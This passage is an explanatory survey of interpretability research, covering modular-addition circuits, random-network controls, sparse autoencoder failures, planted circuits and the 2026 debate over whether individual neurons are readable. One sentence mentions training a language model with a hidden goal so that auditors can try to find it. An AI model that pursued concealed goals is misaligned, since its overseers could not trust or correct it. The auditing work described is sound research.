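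There are good objections to the comparison. Brains evolved, they are noisy and highly parallel, and a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. The games were also poor experiments, since each uses many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording accept both points. They described their work as a test of the "naïve use" of these methods, and thought lesions would have taught them much more if they could have controlled exactly which instructions the chip executed.

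Another objection, which matters more for artificial networks, is that the rules of Donkey Kong are in the game's program and the chip only carries out instructions, so one would not expect to find the game's rules in its transistors. A trained network stores what it has learned in its weights, which gives researchers a better chance of finding parts that serve one task. They can also choose two inputs that differ in a single respect, a form of control that Jonas and Kording lacked.

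Jonas and Kording suggest that a better theory would have helped. Someone who already suspected that the chip contained adders could look for them fairly easily. Researchers succeeded with much the same approach on a network that does addition.

### A network that adds on a circle

In modular addition, the total starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number, so on a 12-hour clock 8 + 6 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to do this on a 113-hour clock. The transformer had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and took two numbers from 0 to 112. The researchers trained it on 30% of the $113^2 = 12{,}769$ possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

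The network is a known system in a weaker sense than the chip, because nobody knew beforehand which method it would learn. But people understand the task completely, and a computer can check a proposed mechanism on every possible input.

From the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out the following procedure:

1. The network places each number on a circle. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and the network represents it by $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$.
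2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two positions into the position of the sum, using identities from school trigonometry, in which $\theta = w_k a$ and $\varphi = w_k b$ are the two angles:

$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\sin\varphi$$

$$\sin(\theta+\varphi) = \sin\theta\cos\varphi + \cos\theta\sin\varphi$$

3. The network compares this position with that of every possible answer $c$ and adds up the results for five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52:

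$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The constants $\alpha_k$ set the weight of each frequency. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer, since $a+b-c$ is then 0 or 113.

Take 100 + 50, which gives 37 on this clock. At frequency 14, the number 100 sits at about 140° and 50 at about 70°. Together they make 210°, which is where 37 sits. One frequency is not enough, though, because some wrong answer always sits almost next to the right one:

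| Candidate answer | Score from frequency 14 alone | Score from all five, equally weighted |
|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 0.998 | 1.40 |

At frequency 14, the answer 45 is nearly tied with 37. The other four arrange the numbers differently around their circles, and only the correct answer gets the maximum score from all five frequencies.

The tests make this case convincing, because many explanations could fit a few neurons. The formula for the scores accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. In 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explains more than 85% of the activity. When the researchers replaced those 433 neurons with the corresponding formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. Removing any of the five frequencies from the outputs made the network much worse. Keeping only those five reduced the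 loss by 70%, so what the explanation leaves out slightly hurt the network's performance.

The network first memorised its training examples and failed on nearly all the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen questions climbed to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues repeatedly removed the five frequencies from the network's outputs during training and measured how much worse it did on the questions it had memorised. The damage grew steadily between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while the ordinary test loss stayed flat. The network was therefore building the circuit well before its test score improved.

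Here, an internal measurement detected a change that a performance metric missed. However, the researchers could make the measurement only because they had already studied the finished network and knew which frequencies to remove. They could not have used it to predict when the score would jump.

The same trigonometric identities also appear in other kinds of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found them in a diffusion model, a type of image generator, that does modular addition with pictures.

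### The Clock and the Pizza

Similar networks can learn different methods for adding on a clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar networks on a 59-hour clock, and both answered every question correctly. One had ordinary attention and added angles, the method just described, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. In the other, they fixed the attention so that it always treated the two numbers equally, and this network used a different method, the Pizza.

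The Pizza network also places the numbers on circles, but then it takes the point halfway between them. All the pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can identify the answer from the pair of opposite pizza slices that contains the midpoint. The trigonometry of the midpoint is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\cos w_k a + \cos w_k b\big) = \cos\!\big(w_k\tfrac{a-b}{2}\big)\cos\!\big(w_k\tfrac{a+b}{2}\big)$$

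with a matching formula for the sines. The network then has to double the angle to get from $\frac{a+b}{2}$ to $a+b$. It can do this without multiplying, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and two neurons that replace negative totals with zero can produce an absolute value between them. The Clock needs to multiply, which ordinary attention makes possible.

The two methods give different scores to a candidate answer $c$:

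$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \big|\cos\!\big(w_k\tfrac{a-b}{2}\big)\big|\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks towards zero when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. A network can compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently. When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 33%, and with three it was 91%. The Clock network was still 100% accurate with three. In the single-circle tests, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's outputs, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

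A test that counted only right answers could not have told these networks apart, even if it covered all 3,481 questions. A tester who could see the scores behind each answer could have noticed that one network was less confident about numbers on opposite sides of a circle. That is still black-box evaluation, although the pattern would be hard to interpret without the theory. The difference doesn't matter in practice to someone who just wants correct sums. It would matter if the network were damaged or retrained, because one method may depend on a circle that the other can do without.

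The Clock and the Pizza are also not the only possibilities. Zhong and colleagues trained many one-layer transformers with different widths and amounts of attention. Of those that reached 100% accuracy, only 34% represented the numbers as circles. Some of the others arranged them along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers did not work out how these networks add. In transformers with two to four layers, the share with circles was between 6% and 12%. These figures come from deliberately varied designs, so they do not give the share for ordinary transformers. But they show that generalising from one well-understood network can be misleading, even on a task this simple.

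*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) replies that the various solutions are versions of one more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders when divided by several other numbers. Both sides could be right, at different levels of description. A researcher who wants a theory of what networks learn may prefer the abstract account, but predicting the effect of removing a circle requires the detailed one.

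### Dead salmon and random networks

The opposite kind of test uses a system with nothing to find. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that the standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional content of the pictures.

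This happened because a scan divides the brain into many small volumes, and the analysis tested each one separately. If noise passes the threshold 5% of the time, 1,000 volumes of pure noise will produce about 50 false positives. Statisticians had long known how to correct for this, and the researchers left the correction out to make their point.

A neural network with random weights is a convenient control for testing interpretability methods. It has the same architecture as a trained network but has learned nothing, so a method that finds an impressive mechanism in it deserves suspicion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an experiment showing that the usual statistical correction does not fully solve this problem. Researchers trained probes on the language model BERT to tell whether film reviews were positive or negative. The probes did far better than guessing at every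 layer, but probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights did so well that the trained model had no statistically significant advantage at any layer.

The probes were accurate because words such as "wonderful" and "boring" already reveal most of what a probe needs, and random layers scramble this information without destroying it. Their accuracy therefore does not show that the model has learned to work out the sentiment. In a similar test on parts of speech, only the middle layers of BERT did better than the random copies.

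A third probe was used to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's representations of their names. The model was Pythia-160m. The word vectors at the input already gave quite good predictions. Random layers made the predictions worse and trained layers made them slightly better, so in this case the later layers had added something. Comparing the results only with guessing would have made that contribution look much larger.

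Sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express each of a model's activations as a combination of a few features, can mislead in the same way. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied them to Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and to copies with random weights. To score the features, they had another language model describe what activated each one, then judge from the description whether highlighted words in a text would activate it. Features from the trained and random models often got similar scores, especially at the larger sizes. Features from a control in which the same word got a new random vector each time it appeared scored close to chance.

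The features of the trained and random models were quite different. In a model with random weights, one feature was active on the word "papers" and another on "trainers". Such features are easy to describe accurately. The later layers of the trained model also had features that covered a range of words, such as terms related to economic development. Heap and colleagues add that sparse autoencoders may well capture what a trained model has learned, but they object to using a high average score as proof of it.

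In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) partly randomised the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. Their partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 in a test of whether editing features changes the right facts. These close scores are a serious problem for both measures, although one of the versions started with random directions but could turn each of them by up to 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning.

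### Testing explanations against alternatives

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They should say exactly what it is meant to explain, compare it with explicit alternatives and report how uncertain it is. The simplest comparison repeats the whole analysis on networks with random weights and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{1 + \text{number of random networks tried}}$$

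If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, $p = 4/101$, or about 0.04. A small value means random weights would rarely produce such a good score. Twenty random networks are enough to get below the conventional threshold of 0.05 if none of them does as well as the trained one.

The choice of alternative depends on the claim. A researcher who thinks a particular layer computes something can randomise only that layer. Keeping the word vectors and randomising everything after them tests whether the information was already in the words. Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe can fit even random labels. Some of these checks add little computing time, so they are practical for large models too.

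An explanation can depend on the choice of examples or the random starting point of the analysis, and researchers can measure this uncertainty by repeating the analysis with different examples and starting points. Several explanations may also fit equally well, as they did for the toy network with six parts, and repetition won't resolve this. Researchers then have to find interventions for which the competing explanations predict different results, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions those are.

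Beating a random network is also a low bar, because a probe can do it by reading information that the model never uses. The comparison rules out only one bad reason for believing an explanation.

People who judge methods only by practical results also need such controls. If a team reports that a sparse autoencoder helps edit facts in a model, it matters whether a partly random one would have helped as much.

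### Planted features and circuits

Random networks can reveal false discoveries, but they contain no learned mechanism for a method to find. To test whether a method finds what is there, researchers use data whose structure they chose themselves. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations by adding together about 20 directions at a time from a list of 3,200. They then trained four designs of sparse autoencoder on these activations, and configured each with the correct number of features and the correct average number active at once.

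When all the features were equally common, one design, called TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, and one found 3 of the 3,200. Yet these three explained about 67% of the variation in the activations, a figure many researchers would consider respectable. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real language models, TopK recovered 43% and the others between 7% and 9%. All four explained about 71% of the variation. They mostly found the common features and missed the rare ones.

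A sparse autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong parts. This is also a safety concern, since a feature for something dangerous might well be rare. But the planted directions were random and independent of one another. Features in a real model probably have more structure, which could make them easier or harder to find.

Other researchers build whole circuits into a model. Tracr, a tool that Google DeepMind researchers released in 2023, converts a short program, such as one that sorts a list or checks whether brackets match, into the weights of a transformer. Because the weights are built from the program, researchers know which attention heads and MLP layers carry out each step, and they can check whether a method for finding circuits is right about each component.

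Compiled transformers look unnatural, however, because most of their weights are zero and they keep variables separate, whereas trained networks tend to mix them. InterpBench, a collection of models from 2024, tries to correct this by training networks to follow a known circuit. During training, researchers swap an intermediate value from one input into the run on another and reward the network if its output changes as the planned program's would. They also train the parts outside the circuit to have no effect on the output. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary network.

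The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which followed in 2025, covers four tasks and five models. It includes an InterpBench model but mainly uses ordinary language models, for which no complete answer key exists. One part compares methods for finding small circuits that reproduce a model's behaviour. The best results came from methods that estimate the importance of every connection at once or learn which connections to keep. The other part tests how well methods locate a particular variable, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. A method trained to find the variable did best, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. The benchmark gives researchers a fair way to compare methods, but a high score on an ordinary model shows only that a circuit passes the benchmark's tests, which different circuits could also pass.

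### From small systems to large ones

Nanda and colleagues' network has fewer than 250,000 weights and performs one task. They still needed a great deal of manual work to explain it, and they note that larger models use more and larger circuits for much harder tasks. Those circuits may share neurons or take over from one another when a researcher switches off part of the model. A method that separates five frequencies in a tiny network has not been tested on circuits like these.

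The researchers also had the advantage of recognising what they found. Mathematicians have studied sines and cosines for centuries, so a repeating pattern in the weights was a strong hint. There is no comparable theory of how to decide whether a request is harmful or a joke is funny. If a language model has its own way of doing this, people might see the mechanism without recognising it, as with the networks that Zhong and colleagues found adding without circles. Planted circuits do little to test whether people can recognise an unfamiliar mechanism, because they come from programs that people wrote and can already read.

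Failures on known systems are easier to learn from. Jonas and Kording ask how methods that cannot explain a simple processor could be expected to explain a brain. The challenge is fair, but a method can fail on a test system for reasons that do not apply elsewhere, and even small changes to a test can matter. When Korznikov and colleagues changed only how often the features occurred, TopK fell from almost perfect to 43%, so either result alone would have been a poor guide to the other.

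Researchers can train a full-sized language model to have a trait they choose, such as a hidden goal, and ask others to find it. They can check only part of what the others find, because they know what they trained the model to do but not how its weights do it.

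## Reading individual neurons and learned features

To explain how a model's weights produce a behaviour, researchers first have to decide which parts of the model to describe. Neurons are the obvious choice, but after *Zoom In* reported in 2020 that some neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, many researchers gave up on them and trained second networks to find better units. In autumn 2026, several teams argued that neurons were good units after all.

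### The cat and car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron, number 4e:55 in InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Language models have such neurons too, and one was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In 2023 Anthropic had someone rate how interpretable the neurons of a small language model were. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

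Polysemantic neurons are hard to work with. A researcher who sees neuron 4e:55 become active cannot tell from that alone whether the picture shows a cat or a car. Switching the neuron off to change how the model handles cars may also affect how it handles cats.

Researchers considered whether a neuron that responded to both cats and cars was detecting some overlooked property they share, such as sleekness. A sleekness detector should also respond to snakes and ferrets, but when they generated many images that strongly activated this neuron, they saw only cats and cars. They concluded that the neuron represented two unrelated features.

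### Many directions in few dimensions

The leading explanation was superposition. On this hypothesis, a network that needs more features than it has neurons gives each feature its own direction in the space of activations and lets the directions overlap slightly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in small networks that had to squeeze many features into a few numbers and then recover them. Such a network stores the feature values $x_1, x_2, \dots$ as one vector $h$ and reads each of them back:

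$$h = \sum_i x_i w_i, \qquad \hat{x}_i = \max(0,\; w_i\cdot h + b)$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, and $b$ is a negative constant that suppresses weak signals.

In two dimensions, only two directions can be perpendicular to each other. But five directions fit if they point to the corners of a pentagon, 72° apart. If each $w_i$ has a squared length of 1.45 and $b$ is −0.45, the network reads back the following:

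| Features that are active (each with value 1) | What the network reads back |
|---|---|
| Feature 1 | Feature 1 at 1.00, all others at 0 |
| Features 1 and 2, which are neighbours | Both at 1.45, all others at 0 |
| Features 1 and 3, which are 144° apart | Feature 2 at 0.45, all others at 0 |

The network makes no mistakes when only one feature is active. When features 1 and 3 occur together, it misses both and outputs one that is absent. Whether superposition is worthwhile therefore depends on how often features coincide. If each of the five is active in 1% of examples, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only 0.1% of examples. If each is active half the time, two or more coincide in 81%. Superposition suits rare features, and most of what a language model has learned comes up rarely.

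Elhage, Hume and colleagues found that their networks switched abruptly between using superposition and not using it. The features formed pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons. Large networks have far more room for superposition, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are usually within about one degree of perpendicular. But the researchers considered it very unclear how much of what they had seen would carry over to real networks.

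The pentagon also shows how superposition would make neurons polysemantic. Suppose the horizontal axis is the activation of one neuron, and feature 1 points straight along that axis. Features 2 and 5 point partly in the same direction, so they also activate the neuron, although they may be unrelated to feature 1.

However, polysemanticity does not prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is one explanation for it. For example, two neurons could represent only two features, in perpendicular directions rotated 45° from the neuron axes. Each neuron would then respond to both features, even though the network stored no more features than it had neurons.

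### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features overlap, researchers need a way to separate them. The standard method since 2023 has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which relies on a large dictionary of features. Each entry is a direction $d_i$ in the space of activations. A layer with 4,000 neurons might get a dictionary of 30,000 entries, of which perhaps 50 are active at once. For an activation vector $x$, the autoencoder calculates how strongly each entry is present, $f_i$, and then tries to rebuild $x$:

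$$f_i = \max(0,\; e_i\cdot x + c_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Training adjusts all the constants and directions to reduce the loss

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero, and the researcher chooses its weight, $\lambda$. The directions $d_i$ all have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the $f_i$ and lengthening the directions. Training doesn't specify what the entries should mean, so researchers, or language models they use, look at the texts that activate an entry and write a label such as "legal contracts" or "the Golden Gate Bridge".

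In Anthropic's 2023 study, the rater scored these entries far better than neurons, with a median of 12 compared with 0. But the penalty can distort what the autoencoder finds. Suppose only one feature is present, with strength 1, and the autoencoder estimates its strength as $f$. The loss is then $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the estimate is 0.9, which is too low even if the autoencoder has found exactly the right direction.

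The penalty also favours merging features that often occur together. Suppose a network represents "red" and "car" in perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. An autoencoder with separate entries for them has a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single entry for "red car" needs a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, so its penalty is only $1.41\lambda$. The dictionary may therefore contain an entry for red cars, even though the network handles colour and object separately. Some designs, such as TopK, replace the penalty with a fixed number of active entries. This removes the first distortion but still favours merging, because a merged feature uses one entry instead of two.

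### What autoencoders leave out

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, wrote that the remaining reconstruction error can make a language model much worse at predicting text. Replacing the residual stream at one layer with the reconstruction from one of the best autoencoders of the time usually reduced the model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying a circuit requires autoencoders at several layers, which can reduce performance further. Bushnaq thought people overlooked this because papers reported the change in loss on an ordinary scale. An increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because improvements get harder as the loss falls.

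Another defect is that the dictionary depends on the training run. Two autoencoders that start from different random values but learn from the same activations end up with partly different entries. If the dictionary were a list of the model's own parts, both runs should produce the same entries. Some entries do recur, and researchers can have more confidence in those, but recurrence doesn't prove that an entry is one of the model's parts, because two runs could both learn "red car" for the reason just given.

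The claim that autoencoders separate features is in doubt. Claflin reports in *Feature Integration Spaces* that they consistently fail to remove polysemanticity, even when their reconstructions are accurate. Autoencoders can still be useful for discovery, but a researcher who wants to know what a network computes has to ask how much of the result comes from the autoencoder itself.

### The cat and car neuron, again

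Nick Cammarata helped write *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In October 2026 he published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that rejects the 2020 interpretation of 4e:55. He argues that researchers misread the best-known examples of polysemanticity and superposition, and that they can study neurons directly without untangling them first.

Under the new interpretation, 4e:55 detects V shapes. According to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (Gao Yunyi, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, pointed fox faces, flames and the jets of water from a fireboat also activate it. Round things, such as balls and wheels, shift its activation in the opposite direction.

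Gao Yunyi explains why the earlier team missed this. They had used a program to generate the image that activated the neuron most, but the program could do this in ways real photographs don't. InceptionV1 was trained on a photo collection with many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appeared in the images and made the neuron look like an animal detector. Cammarata's team constrained the program to activate the neuron more as real photographs do, and they also looked at what suppresses it.

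Researchers had looked for this kind of evidence when they considered sleekness, and it makes the new interpretation plausible. But people can find something in common between almost any two things if they look long enough, so a good further test would be to draw plain Vs of different widths and cats with very round faces, and predict beforehand which ones the neuron responds to. Researchers tested the curve detectors in InceptionV1 in much the same way.

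The other famous example was a car detector that seemed to feed into a group of dog neurons. In 2020 the team thought the network was storing information about cars in the dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron reads that combination. According to Gao Yunyi, the supposed dog neurons detect whether something faces the camera and is symmetrical, and later layers use this for both cars and dogs. The original team had seen only one such circuit, so a large part of the field's original evidence rested on a single case. Cammarata knows of no published example since.

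### Retraining InceptionV1

Cammarata blames the disorder in InceptionV1's later layers on its architecture. He retrained the network with newer improvements designed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%.

He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories, so one neuron might respond to many kinds of car where a larger network had a separate neuron for each kind. This was unexpected under superposition, where a smaller network should pack more unrelated things into each neuron. In an extreme case that Gao Yunyi describes, the team cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were readable, and one that responded to curves and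 rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

These experiments are the best part of the essay because they test predictions of the superposition hypothesis. They are strong evidence that image classifiers of this type do not need superposition to make up for a shortage of neurons. Their implications for language models are less clear, because language models deal with names, facts and phrases that may each come up once in a million words, and superposition causes the least interference when features are rare.

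Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixed neurons by recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect new features during training that develop from those it already detects. For example, one neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who examined the neuron only after training would think it detected two unrelated things.

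The idea could easily explain too much, since someone with enough imagination can connect any two things by a chain of small steps. But researchers can test it by saving copies of a network during training and checking whether the neuron passed through those steps in that order. Cammarata has watched neurons grow in this way and writes that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

### What counts as one job

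The essay's most widely quoted figures come from Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion weights. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Many recent language models use neurons whose activation can be negative:

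$$a = \frac{g\cdot x}{1+e^{-g\cdot x}}\;(u\cdot x)$$

where $x$ comes from the residual stream, and $g$ and $u$ are two sets of weights. The fraction works as a gate. It is close to zero when $g\cdot x$ is strongly negative, and close to $g\cdot x$ itself when that is strongly positive. The second factor, $u\cdot x$, can have either sign. The neuron then adds $a$ times a fixed vector $w$ to the stream, so one pole adds $w$ and the other subtracts it.

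Either pole of a neuron can therefore count as simple even if the other does not. If 90% of poles have one main function, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then both poles have one main function in only about 81% of neurons, and those two functions may differ. The 2023 project counted whole neurons in an older model and used a different measure, so the increase from 1.7% to 90% overstates how much researchers have learned.

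The number of things a neuron appears to respond to also depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. One neuron in Qwen3-32B responds most strongly to the Titanic. Its weaker activations include other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period, so lowering the threshold changes the count from one topic to several related ones. Researchers can set the threshold as a percentile of all activations or as a share of the strongest one, which may give different counts. They also have to decide whether the same idiom in two languages counts as one thing or two.

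Mistakes in the tools can also lower the figure. The Titanic neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next, but it seemed to have unrelated jobs because the tool looked only at earlier words. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and warns against relying on any single "cleanliness" score. He cares more about why things share a neuron than about how many there are, which is reasonable. But if researchers may count any connected set of things as one job, it is hard to say what would count as a polysemantic neuron.

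### Predicting what a neuron will do

A follow-up study from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), addresses part of this problem by testing predictions. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each MLP layer consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The study describes three ways neurons could be bad units: they might rarely have an identifiable role, respond strongly to too many kinds of input to describe briefly, or have activations that can't be predicted from a description.

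Tigges and colleagues tested how many activations matter by setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero at every step, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence comes from its extremes, roughly the top 3% and bottom 3% of its activations.

Tigges and colleagues next traced which earlier components drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into modes. Most neurons have one mode, or one that matters far more than the rest. A neuron that mainly responds to Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

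AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. The researchers tested the descriptions as follows:

- A language model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these simulated values in place of the missing neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
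- A model used the description to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first result is the easiest to achieve, because random text rarely mentions Colorado and even a vague description such as "places in the American West" would pass. Passages about Utah or Wyoming would be a harder test. The simulation is better evidence because the description has to predict how strongly the neuron fires, and because the researchers measured the effect on the model itself. Writing new text also tests the descriptions beyond the examples the agents used to produce them.

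A 2.9% rise in loss is more significant than it sounds. Suppose the model's loss was 2.0, of which 1.7 was due to randomness in the text that no model could predict. The rise of 0.058 is about a fifth of the remaining 0.3. Under the scaling formula from the section on mathematics, with an exponent of $\alpha = 0.15$, a model trained with slightly less than a third of the computing power would have this higher loss. That is a much smaller reduction in computing power than the tenfold or hundredfold one Bushnaq estimated for an autoencoder at one layer, though the two figures come from different models and interventions.

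Before Goodfire returned to neurons, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a circuit needs no more MLP neurons than autoencoder features. Since the neurons are part of the model, using them avoids the autoencoder's reconstruction error and its variation between training runs.

### What a neuron writes

Most studies describe a neuron by the inputs that activate it. Jasmine Shone, who was in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic looked instead at what it adds to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, tested three standard objections to studying neurons:

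| Objection | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron fires on unrelated inputs | Check which concepts its output adds each time | It added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer |
| Each layer represents concepts in its own way | Move a neuron's output to another layer | The output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers |
| Facts are spread over many neurons | Change neurons until the model gets a fact wrong | This usually took many neurons, but they generally represented related concepts |

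One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, fires for questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron looks as mixed as the cat and car neuron, and an automated description based on those inputs did not mention John.

To read such outputs, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, a tool that translates an internal vector into words. Their results answer the first objection in the sense that a neuron adding "John" to two unrelated facts counts as simple, because it does one thing at a time. But switching off this neuron to remove the model's knowledge of the password cracker could also affect its knowledge of the Gospel. The third result raises a similar practical problem, because a fact that depends on many neurons may be hard to delete even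 if people can read how the model recalls it. In a second post, Shone and Dunlap tried the neurons on safety tasks such as detecting harmful text.

### How many neurons there are to read

Tigges and colleagues tested only one model for sparsity. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the measurement to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token if its loss was allowed to rise by 2.9%.

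In the four families of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many.

| Family | Sizes (number of weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
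|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma model uses 286,000 neurons for a single token. A person reading one neuron description per second would need more than three days to finish them, though an AI agent could instead search the list for the neurons relevant to a question. Still, the study shows that the description of a whole model can keep growing even when the description of each part is short.

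inneratom-ai also found that the choice of model flattered Goodfire's result. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has one expert that is always on, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. If it is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together brings the share down to 12% for the same rise in loss. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent tidiness came from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same expert, so that its neurons only ever see a narrow range of inputs. inneratom-ai had not yet checked this in the model that Goodfire used, and measured only how many neurons are needed, not whether their descriptions are right.

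Neurons can also be a poor basis for explanations in other networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in the image classifier AlexNet with principal components, the directions along which a network's activations vary most. Explanations based on the components were more complete and easier to understand. AlexNet dates from 2012, so Cammarata could reply that its architecture is to blame, as he thinks InceptionV1's was.

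### Dividing up the weights

Neurons and autoencoder features are both ways of describing activations, which change with every input. Researchers can also divide up the weights, which stay the same. This is parameter decomposition. It splits each matrix of weights $W$ into simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad Wx = \sum_c u_c\,(v_c\cdot x)$$

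A weight matrix can be split in endless ways, so researchers train the pieces to meet two conditions. The pieces must add up to the original weights, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input, so that switching off the rest hardly changes the output.

A small example shows why the second condition helps. Suppose that one unit computes $2x_1 + x_2$ and another computes $x_1 + 2x_2$. The same weights can be split into two pieces. The first adds $1.5(x_1+x_2)$ to both units. The second adds $0.5(x_1-x_2)$ to the first unit and subtracts it from the other. If the two inputs are always either equal or opposite, only one piece is active at a time, whereas both units are always active. Parameter decomposition would therefore yield these two pieces, which describe the network as handling "equal" and "opposite" inputs by separate mechanisms.

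This approach is attractive because the weights determine what the network does with information. An autoencoder that sees only activations may learn patterns in the data that the network never uses, so researchers have to examine the rest of the network to find out which patterns matter. A piece of the weights is at least part of the network's calculation. But training the pieces is another approximation, and researchers still have to work out what each one does and which of them belong together.

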